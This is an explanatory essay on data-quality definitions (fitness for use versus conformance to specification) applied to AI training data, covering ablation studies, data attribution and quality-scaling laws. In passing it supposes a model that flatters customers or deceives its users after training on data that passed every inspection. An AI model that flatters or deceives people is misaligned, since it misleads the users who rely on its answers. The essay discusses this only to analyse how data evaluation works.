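# Fitness for use and conformance to specification as definitions of quality for AI training data

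## Training data and two definitions of quality

Training data are the examples from which an artificial intelligence model learns. A language model begins as a very large set of random numbers. A training program runs examples through the model, measures how far the model's output is from a target, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. Much of the finished model's abilities and behavior comes from those examples, so anyone who builds, buys or regulates a model has reason to ask whether its training data are good.

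Quality management, which manufacturers developed to control what leaves the factory, defines quality in two main ways. Under fitness for use, data are good to the degree that they serve the purpose they are used for. Under conformance to specification, data are good if they meet requirements written beforehand. A dataset that does well on one definition usually does well on the other. The cases that matter most for safety are the exceptions, where data pass every check but still produce a harmful model, or fail a check although training on them would have done no harm.

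### How models use data

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a corpus of web pages, books and computer code that can run to trillions of words. A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, on people's or other models' ratings of competing answers, or on rewards for completing tasks. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. It includes much of post-training, but also cases such as a hospital training a finished model on a few thousand of its own discharge letters.

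A small team can read a few thousand letters, but a pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read, so developers rely on data filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove documents from a corpus before training. A rule might drop every page with fewer than fifty words. A classifier is a small model that scores each document, for instance on how likely it is to explain how to make a weapon, and the developer discards documents that score above a threshold. Both kinds of filter select documents by their text or source, before the model that will be trained on them exists.

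Evaluators can test a model by giving it questions or tasks and examining what it does. A dataset has no behaviour to examine, so they can read its records, investigate where the records came from, or train a model on them and test that model. A safety evaluation of data assesses whether training on a dataset is acceptably unlikely to produce a harmful model. This is a forecast, and it depends on the model being trained, the other data in the mixture and the length of training, as well as on the dataset itself. A harmful model might help criminals, or it might be misaligned, meaning that its behaviour pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, for example through deception.

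A specification for training data is a written list of requirements that an inspector can check without knowing how the trained model behaves. Some are content requirements, which govern what the records in the dataset contain, such as no home addresses, no duplicate documents, or every answer in French. Others are provenance requirements, which govern where the data came from and how people or machines made, selected and processed it, such as a licence for every source or two annotators for every label.

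### Juran and Crosby

The phrase "fitness for use" comes from Joseph Juran, an American engineer whose *Quality Control Handbook* went through four editions between 1951 and 1988. *Defining Quality* (Reeves and Bednar, 1994) traces how his view changed. In 1951 he split quality into quality of design, which ranks a Cadillac above a Chevrolet although both serve the same purpose, and quality of conformance, the match between a product and its design. By 1962 he had counted eight uses of the word in industry. The one he called most fundamental was the degree to which a product satisfies the wants of a particular consumer. The 1974 edition introduced fitness for use, defined as the extent to which a product successfully serves the purposes of the user. In 1988 he kept that definition and criticised conformance to a standard as incomplete, since a company also has to meet customers' needs. He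 counted people inside the company who receive one another's work as customers too. Reshef's *What Is Quality?* gives a later wording in which products of quality "meet or exceed customer requirements", which brings requirements into the definition that supposedly opposes them.

Philip Crosby, who ran quality for the conglomerate ITT before he wrote *Quality Is Free* (1979), rejected treating quality as a matter of degree. In *Define Quality?*, Crosby (2000) wrote that professionals need a definition they can manage and measure, and that "goodness" doesn't allow either. He had always defined quality as "conformance to requirements". His argument is mostly about money. Once a firm has stated its requirements, it can add up what it costs to miss them, in rework, service calls and warranty claims, and can put quality in the same accounts as everything else. Crosby called this sum the price of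 nonconformance.

In a 1985 BBC interview, which Cherry transcribes in *Process Improvement Strategies*, he gives deliberately ordinary examples of requirements, such as drilling a one-inch hole to within a ten-thousandth of an inch or answering the phone before the third ring. A Rolls-Royce that conforms to all its requirements is a quality car, and so is a Mini that conforms to all of its own. In this sense, a product either has quality or lacks it. Fitness for use is a matter of degree, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer from it must first decide how much fitness is enough.

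Whether a claim about quality is true can depend on the definition. Crosby's best-known slogan was that quality is free, because doing the work correctly the first time costs less than doing it again. Nicholls (1992) replied in *Is quality free?* that this may hold for conformance, but that high or superior quality is most definitely not free. For a data supplier, removing malformed records early may well pay for itself, but hiring physicians to write better medical answers is an expense, even if it brings in revenue later.

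### Excellence, value and loss

Juran's and Crosby's definitions of quality are two of several. In *What Does "Product Quality" Really Mean?*, Garvin (1984) found that scholars in philosophy, economics, marketing and operations management had each studied quality from their own viewpoint and in their own terms, and he sorted their work into five approaches. UMass Lowell's *Definitions of Quality* briefly defines each one. The transcendent approach, from philosophy, equates quality with excellence. The product-based approach, from economics, measures the amount of some attribute. The user-based approach defines quality as fitness for intended use, the manufacturing-based approach defines it as conformance to specifications, and the value-based approach considers it in relation to price.

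All five approaches appear in discussions of training data, often in the same conversation. An engineer who calls a corpus "high-quality text" because it consists of well-edited prose is using something close to the transcendent approach. One who boasts about how many languages it contains is using the product-based approach. Neither engineer has claimed that the corpus makes a better model.

A decade after Garvin, Reeves and Bednar reviewed definitions of quality under slightly different headings (excellence, value, conformance to specifications, and meeting or exceeding customers' expectations) and concluded that no universal definition exists. Studies of whether quality raises market share or profit had reached conflicting results, which they attributed largely to researchers using the same word for different things they were measuring.

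Reeves and Bednar explain why conformance took hold as a definition of quality. By 1850, American armouries at Springfield and Harper's Ferry were producing small arms from interchangeable parts, a system that depended on conformance because a part that missed its specification would not fit the next gun. Conformance is also easy to measure and to compare between firms and over time, and for an industrial customer who orders to an exact standard, it may be all that quality means. But Reeves and Bednar point out that most consumers neither know nor care about internal specifications, that specifications don't change as preferences do, and that a firm absorbed in its own standards may miss what competitors are doing. Their example is Henry Ford, who led the world in meeting specifications in the 1920s while General Motors won buyers with colours and styling that the Model T lacked.

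The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi instead defined quality by the loss that a product causes society after it leaves the factory, with a smaller loss meaning a better product. He usually modelled the loss as L(y) = k(y − m)², where y is the measured value of some characteristic, m is its target and k is a constant that converts squared deviation into money. If shafts have a tolerance of 0.10 millimetres either side of the target, one that is off by 0.01 and one that is off by 0.09 both conform, but by Taguchi's formula the second causes 81 times the loss. A shaft that is off by 0.11 fails inspection, although its loss is only about one and a half times that of the shaft that is off by 0.09. A data filter with a threshold likewise treats a document just below the cut-off the same as one far below it.

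Taguchi's definition also counts harm to people other than the user. Fitness for use is judged by the user's purpose, so a dataset can be fit even if the resulting model harms somebody else. For example, a fraudster who fine-tunes a model on persuasive scam letters has data that are fit for his use. A safety evaluation that relies on fitness for use must therefore define the use to include not harming third parties.

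### From products to data

Richard Wang and Diane Strong extended the dispute to databases. In the early 1990s, firms trying to improve their data focused mainly on accuracy. In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) instead defined data quality as fitness for use by data consumers, and they asked consumers what that involved. They argued that researchers who choose quality attributes by intuition or derive them from theory study how people produce data but overlook how they use it.

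They began with 25 people from industry and 112 business students with work experience, who came up with 179 attributes of good data. A second questionnaire went to 1,500 alumni of a business school, asking them to rate 118 attributes on a scale from 1, extremely important, to 9, not important. From the 355 usable replies a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings move together, extracted twenty dimensions. Thirty further subjects then sorted cards bearing the dimensions into piles, 18 of them freely and 12 into categories that the researchers had named by then. Five dimensions dropped out because the subjects could not agree where they belonged and the alumni had not rated them highly. The remaining fifteen fall into four categories:

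- intrinsic quality: accuracy, objectivity, believability and reputation;
- contextual quality: added value, relevance, timeliness, completeness and an appropriate amount of data;
- representational quality: interpretability, ease of understanding, consistency and concision of format;
- accessibility: access and security.

Of the 118 attributes, "accurate" came first with an average of 1.77, just ahead of "correct" with 1.82, so the consumers agreed with the database managers that accuracy mattered but considered their view of quality too narrow. Wang and Strong had expected completeness to belong with accuracy, as a property of the data alone. Only four of the 18 free sorters put it there, while twelve put it with relevance, presumably because people can't judge whether data are complete without knowing what they are for.

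It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. The respondents read data to make business decisions, whereas the "consumer" of a training set is an optimisation procedure. Ease of understanding, for example, matters to a manager but has no obvious counterpart for a model in pretraining. One of the five dimensions that dropped out was traceability, the ability to follow data back to their source, which buyers of training data now have strong legal and security reasons to want. Wang and Strong conceded that a survey could not prove their list correct or complete, and that their evidence for the framework's usefulness was anecdotal. But their starting point, fitness for use, has lasted. Thirty years later, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) still open the data quality chapter of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* with it.

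Beverly Kahn joined Strong and Wang in 2002 to reintroduce conformance as a standard of quality. Their *Information Quality Benchmarks* treats information as both a product and a service, and judges each by whether it conforms to specifications and whether it meets or exceeds consumers' expectations. Freedom from error falls under the product's conformance, timely delivery under the service's conformance, and relevance under the product's ability to meet expectations. This settles the dispute between the two definitions by assigning some dimensions to the inspector and the others to the user. It works as long as the two sets of results can be reported separately, but it provides no way to decide whether to train on a dataset that the inspector approves and the user finds useless.

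The two definitions rely on different evidence. Suppose an AI system does its users' work well when it draws on the English Wikipedia and fails at the same work when it draws on the Estonian one. The system has not changed, so the difference must come from the data, and under fitness for use the English edition is of higher quality for this purpose. This judgment rests on the system's results and does not require reading the articles. An inspector who follows Crosby would instead check the articles for references and signs of review by other editors, and could certify the Estonian edition as good while the system's answers remained poor.

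An inspector can check only what is accessible and what somebody thought to put on the list, and a few convenient measures can create a false impression of quality. Someone who judges from results learns that the Estonian edition failed, but not why. The edition may have too few articles, or the system may be bad at Estonian, in which case a different system might reverse the ranking. A different task, such as answering questions about Estonian parish history, might also reverse it. A verdict of fitness therefore applies to the combination of data, system and use, not to the data alone.

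### Nonconformities and defects

Some industries call a missed requirement a nonconformity and a failure in use a defect. The international standards body ISO makes much the same distinction for software. Crosby's performance standard, "zero defects", can mislead because he meant that everybody should meet the requirements the first time, which in these terms is zero nonconformities.

A product can have either fault without the other, so there are four combinations. The table shows them for a company fine-tuning an assistant to answer its customers' questions.

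| Combination | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming and fit | Licensed, error-free question-and-answer pairs, after which the assistant answers well | Both definitions accept |
| Conforming and unfit | Equally clean pairs in which the answer always agrees with the customer, so that the assistant learns to flatter | False pass |
| Nonconforming and fit | Forum posts that break a spelling rule but teach the assistant to understand misspelt questions | False rejection |
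| Nonconforming and unfit | Files of garbled characters that fail inspection and teach nothing | Both definitions reject |

A false pass is a dataset that meets its specification but is unfit for its use, and a false rejection is one that fails its specification but is fit for its use. Wang and Strong report a false pass at an investment firm, where managers believed their databases were perfect because they were accurate. The firm's data consumers disagreed. Some could not tell where figures had come from and so could not judge whether to believe them. Some received data too late for their tasks. Others saw amounts that did not specify the currency (dollars, pounds or yen) or the unit (thousands or millions), so they could misread a correct figure by a factor of a thousand.

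Crosby gives an example of a false rejection in the BBC interview, though he uses it to make the opposite point. He imagines a part that is "not quite round enough but we can use it anyway". The head of a typical British or American company, he says, will ask engineering, and if engineering approves, the company will use the part. Mr Honda, he says, would reach for his ceremonial sword. Crosby does not dispute that the part would work, but he objects that a management which signs waivers never takes its requirements seriously, and that its staff notice. The obvious reply is that scrapping a usable part costs money and protects no customer. But his point about waivers has some force with training data, because a developer who overrides a failed check before training is guessing how the model will turn out, probably with a deadline near.

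False passes are also easier to detect than false rejections. A false pass becomes visible once the model misbehaves, if somebody runs the right test. A false rejection usually stays hidden, because nobody trains on the discarded data or sees the better model it would have produced. A developer who learns only from visible mistakes will therefore tend to keep adding requirements.

A dataset's place in the table also depends on its use. A collection of abusive comments, each labeled "abusive", is fit for training a classifier to detect abuse but unfit as a set of example replies for training a chat assistant. Whether it conforms to a given specification is the same in both cases.

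### How far the definitions are rivals

Juran and Crosby both cared about the customer as well as the specification. In IndustryWeek's interview *Philip Crosby*, Crosby says that requirements must be "carefully thought-out" and should improve as the company gets smarter, and that the company has to make its customers successful. Reeves and Bednar list both men among the main advocates of conformance, and say the whole group wanted specifications to be driven by what customers want. In *Real Quality For Real Engineers*, the software engineer McConnell (2002) also found that the experts agreed on the importance of the customer's view. He preferred Crosby's definition for examining software, but cautioned that projects tend to elicit some of a customer's requirements and miss others.

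Walter Shewhart, the Bell engineer who founded statistical quality control, had already described the engineer's work in a way that leaves room for both definitions. According to Reeves and Bednar, his 1931 book gave the engineer two tasks: to translate what consumers want into physical characteristics of the product, and then to make products that stay within the set standards for those characteristics, apart from differences due to chance. Conformance measures success at the second task but not the first. False passes and false rejections come from doing the first task badly.

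Let S be the set of datasets that meet a specification, and F the set of datasets that are fit for a given use, by some agreed threshold. The two definitions agree exactly when S = F. False passes are datasets in S but not in F, and false rejections are datasets in F but not in S. Adding a requirement can remove datasets from S but cannot add any, so a longer specification may reduce false passes, but it cannot reduce false rejections and may well increase them. To reduce both, people have to replace requirements with better ones, which takes evidence about F from outside the specification.

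So the two definitions are compatible while a firm is writing its requirements, but they can conflict when it has to judge a particular product. Suppose that a dataset meets every requirement and the model trained on it turns out to deceive its users. Juran would call the data bad. Crosby would say that the supplier delivered quality but the company asked for the wrong thing, so it should rewrite its requirements for the next delivery. These judgments lead to different answers about who pays and whether to withdraw the model.

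Juran and Crosby also differ over who decides what the use requires. In *I'm the guru who was wrong*, an interview with Cabanis-Brewin (1997), Crosby called it silly to let customers define the requirements, because they do not always know what they want. He said American electronics firms once asked people whether they would use a machine that sent a copy of a document to somebody else's desk. People said no, and Japanese firms went ahead and built the fax. The story is stronger evidence against surveys than against Juran's definition, since the fax did prove fit for use. Still, it shows that what customers need, what they say they want and what the written requirements specify can all differ, and a company that trains a model on what its users say they like may have the same problem.

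A specification for training data should include only requirements that an inspector can check without knowing how the trained model behaves. Crosby's broad notion of a requirement would also allow a clause stating that no model trained on the data shall deceive anyone. Conformance would then guarantee honesty by definition, and the two definitions of quality would no longer compete. But nobody could check such a clause by inspecting the data, so a supplier could not know on the day of delivery whether the dataset conformed. Crosby's definition would lose the advantage he claimed for it, that people can measure against it and act in time. Under the restriction, fitness depends on how well needs are translated into requirements. This translation is hardest for a general-purpose model, which is released for many tasks, most of which its developer does not know in advance.

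## Measuring fitness for use by training on the data

To measure fitness for use, somebody has to name the uses, the way of training and the scale on which to score the result. Let D be a dataset and A a training procedure, so that A(D) is the model that comes out of training on D. Let w(u) be the weight of a use u, and let V(A(D), u) be the value of the model for that use, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. The fitness of D is the sum over all uses:

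F(D) = Σᵤ w(u) × V(A(D), u)

Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts discharge letters (weight 0.7) and translates them for patients (weight 0.3). After training on one dataset, the model scores 0.8 at drafting and 0.5 at translating, which gives a fitness of 0.71. Training on a second dataset gives scores of 0.7 and 0.9, or 0.76 overall, so the hospital should prefer the second. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, however, the first dataset has the higher fitness, 0.77 compared with 0.72, even though neither dataset has changed. The sum can also include harm to other people, for example by giving a negative value to compliance with requests for help with fraud. For a general-purpose model, choosing the weights is itself a problem.

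Statisticians arrived at nearly the same definition. *On information quality* (Kenett and Shmueli, 2014) defines "InfoQ" as the potential of a dataset to achieve a specific goal using a given method of analysis. JMP, a maker of statistics software, writes it as U(f(X | g)), where X is the dataset, f the method, g the goal and U a measure of utility. The training procedure A corresponds to f, the value V to U, and each use to a goal. Unlike the sum, which covers many uses, InfoQ covers one goal at a time. Kenett and Shmueli distinguish InfoQ from the quality of the data and from the quality of the analysis, since it depends on both and on how well the data and the analysis suit each other.

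In *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) define a good dataset as one that produces a good model. They first call a model good if its average error over all the cases it will be used on is low, then amend this because a model whose average error is close to zero can still be wrong for almost everyone in a small group, and an accurate model can leak the private records it was trained on. Average error weights each kind of case by how often it occurs, which is only one possible choice of w(u).

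### Varying only the data

V(A(D), u) has no known formula, so researchers estimate it by experiment. The standard experiment, a data ablation, has five steps:

1. Choose a model design, a size and a training budget.
2. Prepare versions of the dataset that differ in one respect, such as the filter.
3. Train a new model on each version, with the same settings and the same amount of text.
4. Give all the models the same tests.
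5. Repeat with different random starting points and samples of the data, and compare the averages.

Unless the model and training are held fixed, a better score might come from a larger model or a longer run. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, saw this problem throughout earlier research and built a public benchmark to remove it. Entrants start with 240 trillion tokens (word fragments) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filter this text or mix in other sources, then train a model with fixed code at one of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). One run takes about 26 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip at the smallest scale and 7,300 hours at the largest. The benchmark has 53 tasks, and its main score averages 22 of them, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

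Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments and found that filtering with a classifier mattered most. The classifier learns from examples of good text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data scored 35.7 when those examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were instructions with answers, plus popular posts from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. An editor would probably have judged Wikipedia the better written of the two sources. The researchers report that human judgments of quality had only limited value for finding the documents that help.

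Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used ablations to make nearly every decision about a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters on each version of the data, with different random samples and starting points, usually on 28 billion tokens. In all, they trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 H100 hours. They chose tests whose scores varied little between samples, rose steadily during training and exceeded chance. These tests give precise comparisons, but they exclude any use at which a small model shows no progress. A dataset can also affect behaviour that no test covers.

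Penedo and colleagues found that removing more duplicates can make training data less fit for use, although the absence of duplicates looks like a safe requirement for any specification. They removed near-duplicates across all 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, working backwards from the newest, and lost up to 90 percent of the oldest ones. Models trained on the remaining 4 trillion tokens performed little better than models trained on the text with its duplicates. For a snapshot from 2013, they then compared the 31 billion tokens they had kept with 171 billion they had discarded, after removing duplicates within the discarded part. The discarded text produced the better model. The kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages recur from one snapshot to the next and so lose their older copies. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion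 tokens and gave better results, but a specification that prohibited duplicates across snapshots would reject that dataset.

When datasets are compared by training a model on each with the same settings, the choice of settings can decide which dataset does better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 125 million parameters on the best corpus from DataComp-LM and on a variant with stricter removal of duplicates, using two similar learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters). The original corpus did better at the lower rate, and the variant did better at the slightly higher one. Li and colleagues had reported experiments suggesting that gains from better data were largely independent of such settings, and this reversal on their own corpus counts against that.

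Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the test loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text, by approximately −ηa + ½η²b, where a measures how well the step on this dataset points towards lower test loss and b measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. If one dataset has a = 3 and b = 10 and another has a = 2 and b = 2, the first reduces the loss more at η = 0.1 (by 0.25, compared with 0.19), but the second reduces it more at η = 0.3 (by 0.51, compared with 0.45).

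Companies tune these settings to the data before a large run. Wang and colleagues therefore propose ranking each dataset by its result under the settings that suit it best. This treats the tuning as part of A. The comparison becomes more realistic but takes considerably more compute.

### The contribution of one document

An ablation compares whole datasets, but a developer who finds a fault in a model wants to know which documents caused it. Measuring a document's effect directly means computing F(D) minus the fitness of D without that document, which takes a new training run for every document. Data attribution methods estimate this difference with less computation.

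*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution (2026)* describes two main families of attribution methods. The first, influence functions, uses the slope of the finished model's loss to calculate how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more. The exact calculation requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) calls this intractable for large language models, but reports that approximations that need less computation have been applied to models with as many as 70 billion parameters.

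Methods in the other family retrain many models on random subsets of the data and look for a pattern. The usual pattern is a linear datamodel, which predicts the loss on a test case z after training on a subset S as

f̂(S) = Σ τᵢ, summed over every example i in S

where τᵢ is a fixed contribution from example i. *Datamodels* (2022) reports a nearly perfect match between such predictions and the outputs of image classifiers trained on new subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. The comparison used the average output of 100 models for each subset, which removes most of the luck in training.

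Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) report much weaker results in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, using an estimate based on influence functions that requires less computation. Their measure, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses over random subsets of the training data, so a perfect score is 1. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, their best score was about 0.21. They attribute this to the crudeness of current estimates and to randomness in training, both of which affect a developer who trains one large model.

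A document may also score highly for the wrong reason. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check whether the top-scoring documents had the property in question. If the test case is a rude answer about tax, a method might pick out documents about tax instead of rude ones. Different methods can also pick out different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. This matters in practice if rights holders are to be paid according to their influence on a model.

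A document's value depends on what else is in the dataset, so even perfect estimates would not give each document a value of its own. If a model needs two copies of a fact to learn it and the corpus holds three, removing any one copy has no effect, but removing all three stops the model from learning the fact. Li and colleagues found a similar effect among whole sources. Adding Wikipedia, books and other well-regarded text to C4, an older web corpus, raised the score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by 2.2 points, but adding the same sources to the team's own filtered corpus lowered the score by 1.2 points.

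### Quality as a single number

Buyers and planners would still like a single figure for quality, comparable to the purity of a metal. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, propose one and put it into a formula that predicts a model's loss:

L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

The letters A and D have new meanings here. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second as the data grow. Q is the quality of the data, from just above 0 to 1, and γ sets how strongly quality affects the loss. When Q = 1, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law, which developers have used since 2022 to divide a budget between model size and data.

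Subramanyam and colleagues defined Q as the share of uncorrupted samples. They tested the law on English-to-German translation and next-token prediction, using three dataset sizes for each, up to 2 million sentence pairs and 10 billion tokens respectively. They varied Q across seven levels, from 1.0 down to 0.5, by corrupting some of the samples. In each corrupted sample, they blanked half the tokens for translation or replaced half with random ones for next-token prediction. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 63 runs per task. The loss followed the law closely, with γ at about 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for next-token prediction.

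Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that language models are robust to moderate corruption because their fitted γ is below the value of at least 1 that classical theories of noisy data suggest. The comparison is doubtful because those theories describe an effective number of tokens, D × Q^γ, which the law then raises to the power β, while the fitted γ stands outside that power. Dividing the fitted γ by β makes the two comparable and gives about 0.7 for translation and 1.0 for next-token prediction. With an exponent of 1.0, 10 billion tokens at Q = 0.5 are equivalent to about 5 billion clean ones, so the damaged half of the corpus contributed almost nothing.

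The experiments also used one model size for each task, so they provide no estimate of A or α and cannot show whether Q measures the same thing for larger models. The law implies that it does, because two datasets differ only in the term D^β Q^γ, which does not contain N. The dataset that is better for a small model should therefore also be better for a large one.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found otherwise. They compared datasets by the lowest loss a model could reach on each, at any model size and length of training, however much compute that took. Their models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters, and their samples of Common Crawl from 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They tried five filters on the smallest sample. The mildest kept about half of the text, and the strictest, the full DataComp-LM procedure, kept 2.1 percent.

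For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample looked unlikely ever to catch up with four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five after enough training. Mohri and colleagues then added documents with their words in random order. These made the smallest model worse, but a 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough did better with them than without, even when there was several times as much scrambled text as original text. A scrambled sentence about Paris still puts "Paris" near "France", and a large model can apparently learn from that without confusing the scrambled word order with normal prose.

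The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the smallest sample, so models trained on them saw the same text very many times. The comparison therefore partly reflected the amount of data as well as its quality. To address this, Mohri and colleagues repeated it on larger samples with a milder filter that keeps 13 percent of the text. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on filtered text after about one pass through 670 million unfiltered tokens, and after about ten passes when the unfiltered sample had 10 billion. Extrapolating to the whole 240-trillion-token archive, they expect unfiltered text to produce the better model at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10²⁶, some 2,000 times fewer, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

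Two other papers from 2026 favour filtering, but neither tests that regime. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that training on 172 billion filtered tokens gave better results on eight tasks than training on a random selection of the same size. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) finds that for German, several passes over a small filtered set beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered one. Mohri and colleagues agree that filters help when computing power is limited, and in their experiments unfiltered text often needed several passes to outperform filtered text.

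They measured how well models predicted ordinary text, which does not show how unfiltered data affect a model's behavior, so the effects of toxic text need separate evidence. They also expect false statements to harm models of any size, since a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. In a brief check of Common Crawl against exam questions, they found at least ten times as many documents supporting the right answer as contradicting it.

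The law was not designed for repeated passes over the same text, so these results do not refute it for the training it was meant to describe. They do count against treating Q as a property of the data alone, because the same pages hurt one model and helped another. A certificate giving the pages' quality as 0.6 would have to specify the model size and length of training to which that figure applies.

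### The order of the data

Training runs that use the same sources and the same model can still differ in when each kind of text is introduced. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens that included two kinds of safety data: harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one set of runs, they also added a warning marker to harmful passages. They introduced the safety data at the start, after 20 percent of training or after 60 percent, and the models trained only on safe text until then. A fourth group trained only on safe text throughout.

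The best time to introduce the safety data depended on how text was generated from the finished model. With ordinary sampling from the ten most likely next tokens, the pretrained models were least likely to complete harmful requests when the safety data was introduced after 20 or 60 percent of training. Models trained only on safe text were the most likely to complete them. Sam and colleagues also tried a search procedure that drops any draft likely to lead to the warning marker, and with this procedure, introducing the safety data at the very beginning worked best. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's refusals, the models that first received safety data at 20 percent were the safest under ordinary sampling.

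Runs that started earlier also used more safety data in total, so timing and quantity varied together. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. This rules out quantity as the whole explanation but does not separate the effects of quantity and timing. In the fitness formula, A has to include the order of the data, so a dataset delivered without a training schedule has no single fitness for safety. V has to include how the model generates its answers.

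### Cost and scale

A dataset's fitness for use is unknown until a model has been trained on it. Comparing ten filters at the largest DataComp-LM scale would take 73,000 H100 hours, even though the models at that scale are far smaller than those companies sell. Developers therefore train small models on each candidate dataset and assume that the ranking will hold for larger models.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive test of this assumption. It trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes and three random starting points. It then measured how often comparing small models' results correctly predicts which of two corpora is better for a model with a billion parameters, where guessing would be right half the time. Khaddaj and colleagues ran a similar test with ten corpora, and the other two studies in the table checked their own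 rankings.

| Study | Small model | Target model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 412 million parameters | 6.9 billion | Correlation of 0.84 across ten methods |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 150 million | 1 billion | Right choice in about 80 percent of pairs |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 57 million | 760 million | High on four of six test sets, lower on two |
| Wang and colleagues | 125 million | 1 billion, tuned to each dataset | Rank correlation above 0.95 with a very low learning rate |

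Results vary widely between uses, which the averages don't show. Magnusson and colleagues could predict the winner on a test of easy science questions with a hundred-thousandth of the computing power. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they did little better than chance until they looked at partly trained versions of the target models. Eight methods of extrapolating from several small sizes did no better than ranking the corpora at one size. Random variation could also make repeated runs of the same billion-parameter model on the same corpus differ by about two percentage points, enough to reverse a close comparison.

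Small models can sometimes be used to compare training data for abilities they lack. Khaddaj and colleagues found that even when a small model's answers on a test were no better than chance, its loss still changed with the training data, and ranking corpora by that loss gave much the same order as the large model did. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' low learning rate makes the ranking more reliable, although it leaves the small model less well trained.

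The target models in these tests had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests measured general ability and text prediction, not deception or other misalignment. The crossover that Mohri and colleagues found is harder to detect with small models, because it depends on long training as well as model size. A developer who ranked the study's datasets using 15-million-parameter models would keep the filters at every scale, even where the unfiltered text was better.

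## Checking data against a specification

The formal definition of conformance is simpler than that of fitness. Let S now stand for the specification itself, with requirements r₁, r₂, ..., rₘ, each of which is either true or false of a dataset D. Then

D conforms to S if and only if rᵢ(D) is true for every i from 1 to m.

The definition of conformance does not include the training procedure A, the weights w(u) or the values V, so a supplier and a buyer checking the same data against the same list should reach the same verdict, whatever the buyer goes on to train. The definition also allows no trade-offs. In the hospital example, better translation made up for worse drafting, but a dataset that meets 99 of 100 requirements does not conform, however far it exceeds those 99.

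A requirement can include a tolerance for imperfection. A dataset with a single home address in it fails the requirement "no record contains a home address" but may meet the requirement "at most one record in a thousand contains a home address". An inspector who reads only a sample can gather good evidence that a dataset meets the second requirement, but cannot establish that it meets the first.

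### Four kinds of requirement

Requirements on training data concern its content, provenance or documentation. Content requirements apply to single records or to the distribution of records. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2024) defines data quality as fitness for purpose, but an inspector could check most of the twelve metrics it lists without training a model. Some of the examples in the table are adapted from the survey.

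| Kind | Example | What the inspector does |
|---|---|---|
| Single records | Every customer in an insurance dataset has a date of birth | Looks at each record on its own |
| Distribution of records | The commonest diagnosis has at most 100 times as many records as the rarest | Counts across the whole dataset |
| Provenance | Every medical term comes directly from a hospital's own system | Traces records to their source through contracts and logs |
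| Documentation | A file delivered with the data names their owner and intended use | Reads the file |

Even a requirement on single records can need outside information to check. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a postal code entered as 79200 instead of 80000. The number is only 1 percent off and looks valid, but the letter does not arrive. A format rule can't catch this error, so the inspector needs a list of correct addresses to compare against.

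Developers often cut datasets down and merge them. Requirements on individual records still hold after these changes, but requirements on the dataset as a whole may not. If every record in two datasets has a date of birth, so does every record in the merged dataset and in any part of it. But two suppliers may each deliver a dataset without duplicates, and if both copied the same encyclopedia, the merged dataset will contain many duplicates. Removing records can also upset a balance between diagnoses that the full dataset had. A buyer who mixes certified datasets therefore has to repeat some of the checks on the mixture.

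A dataset can meet a provenance requirement while a word-for-word copy of it fails, because one was licensed and the other stolen. An inspector cannot tell them apart by reading the text and has to trust paperwork that somebody may have forged or filled in carelessly. Documentation requirements are the easiest to check and probably the weakest, because a file can have every heading filled in and still be wrong.

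### What ISO means by a requirement

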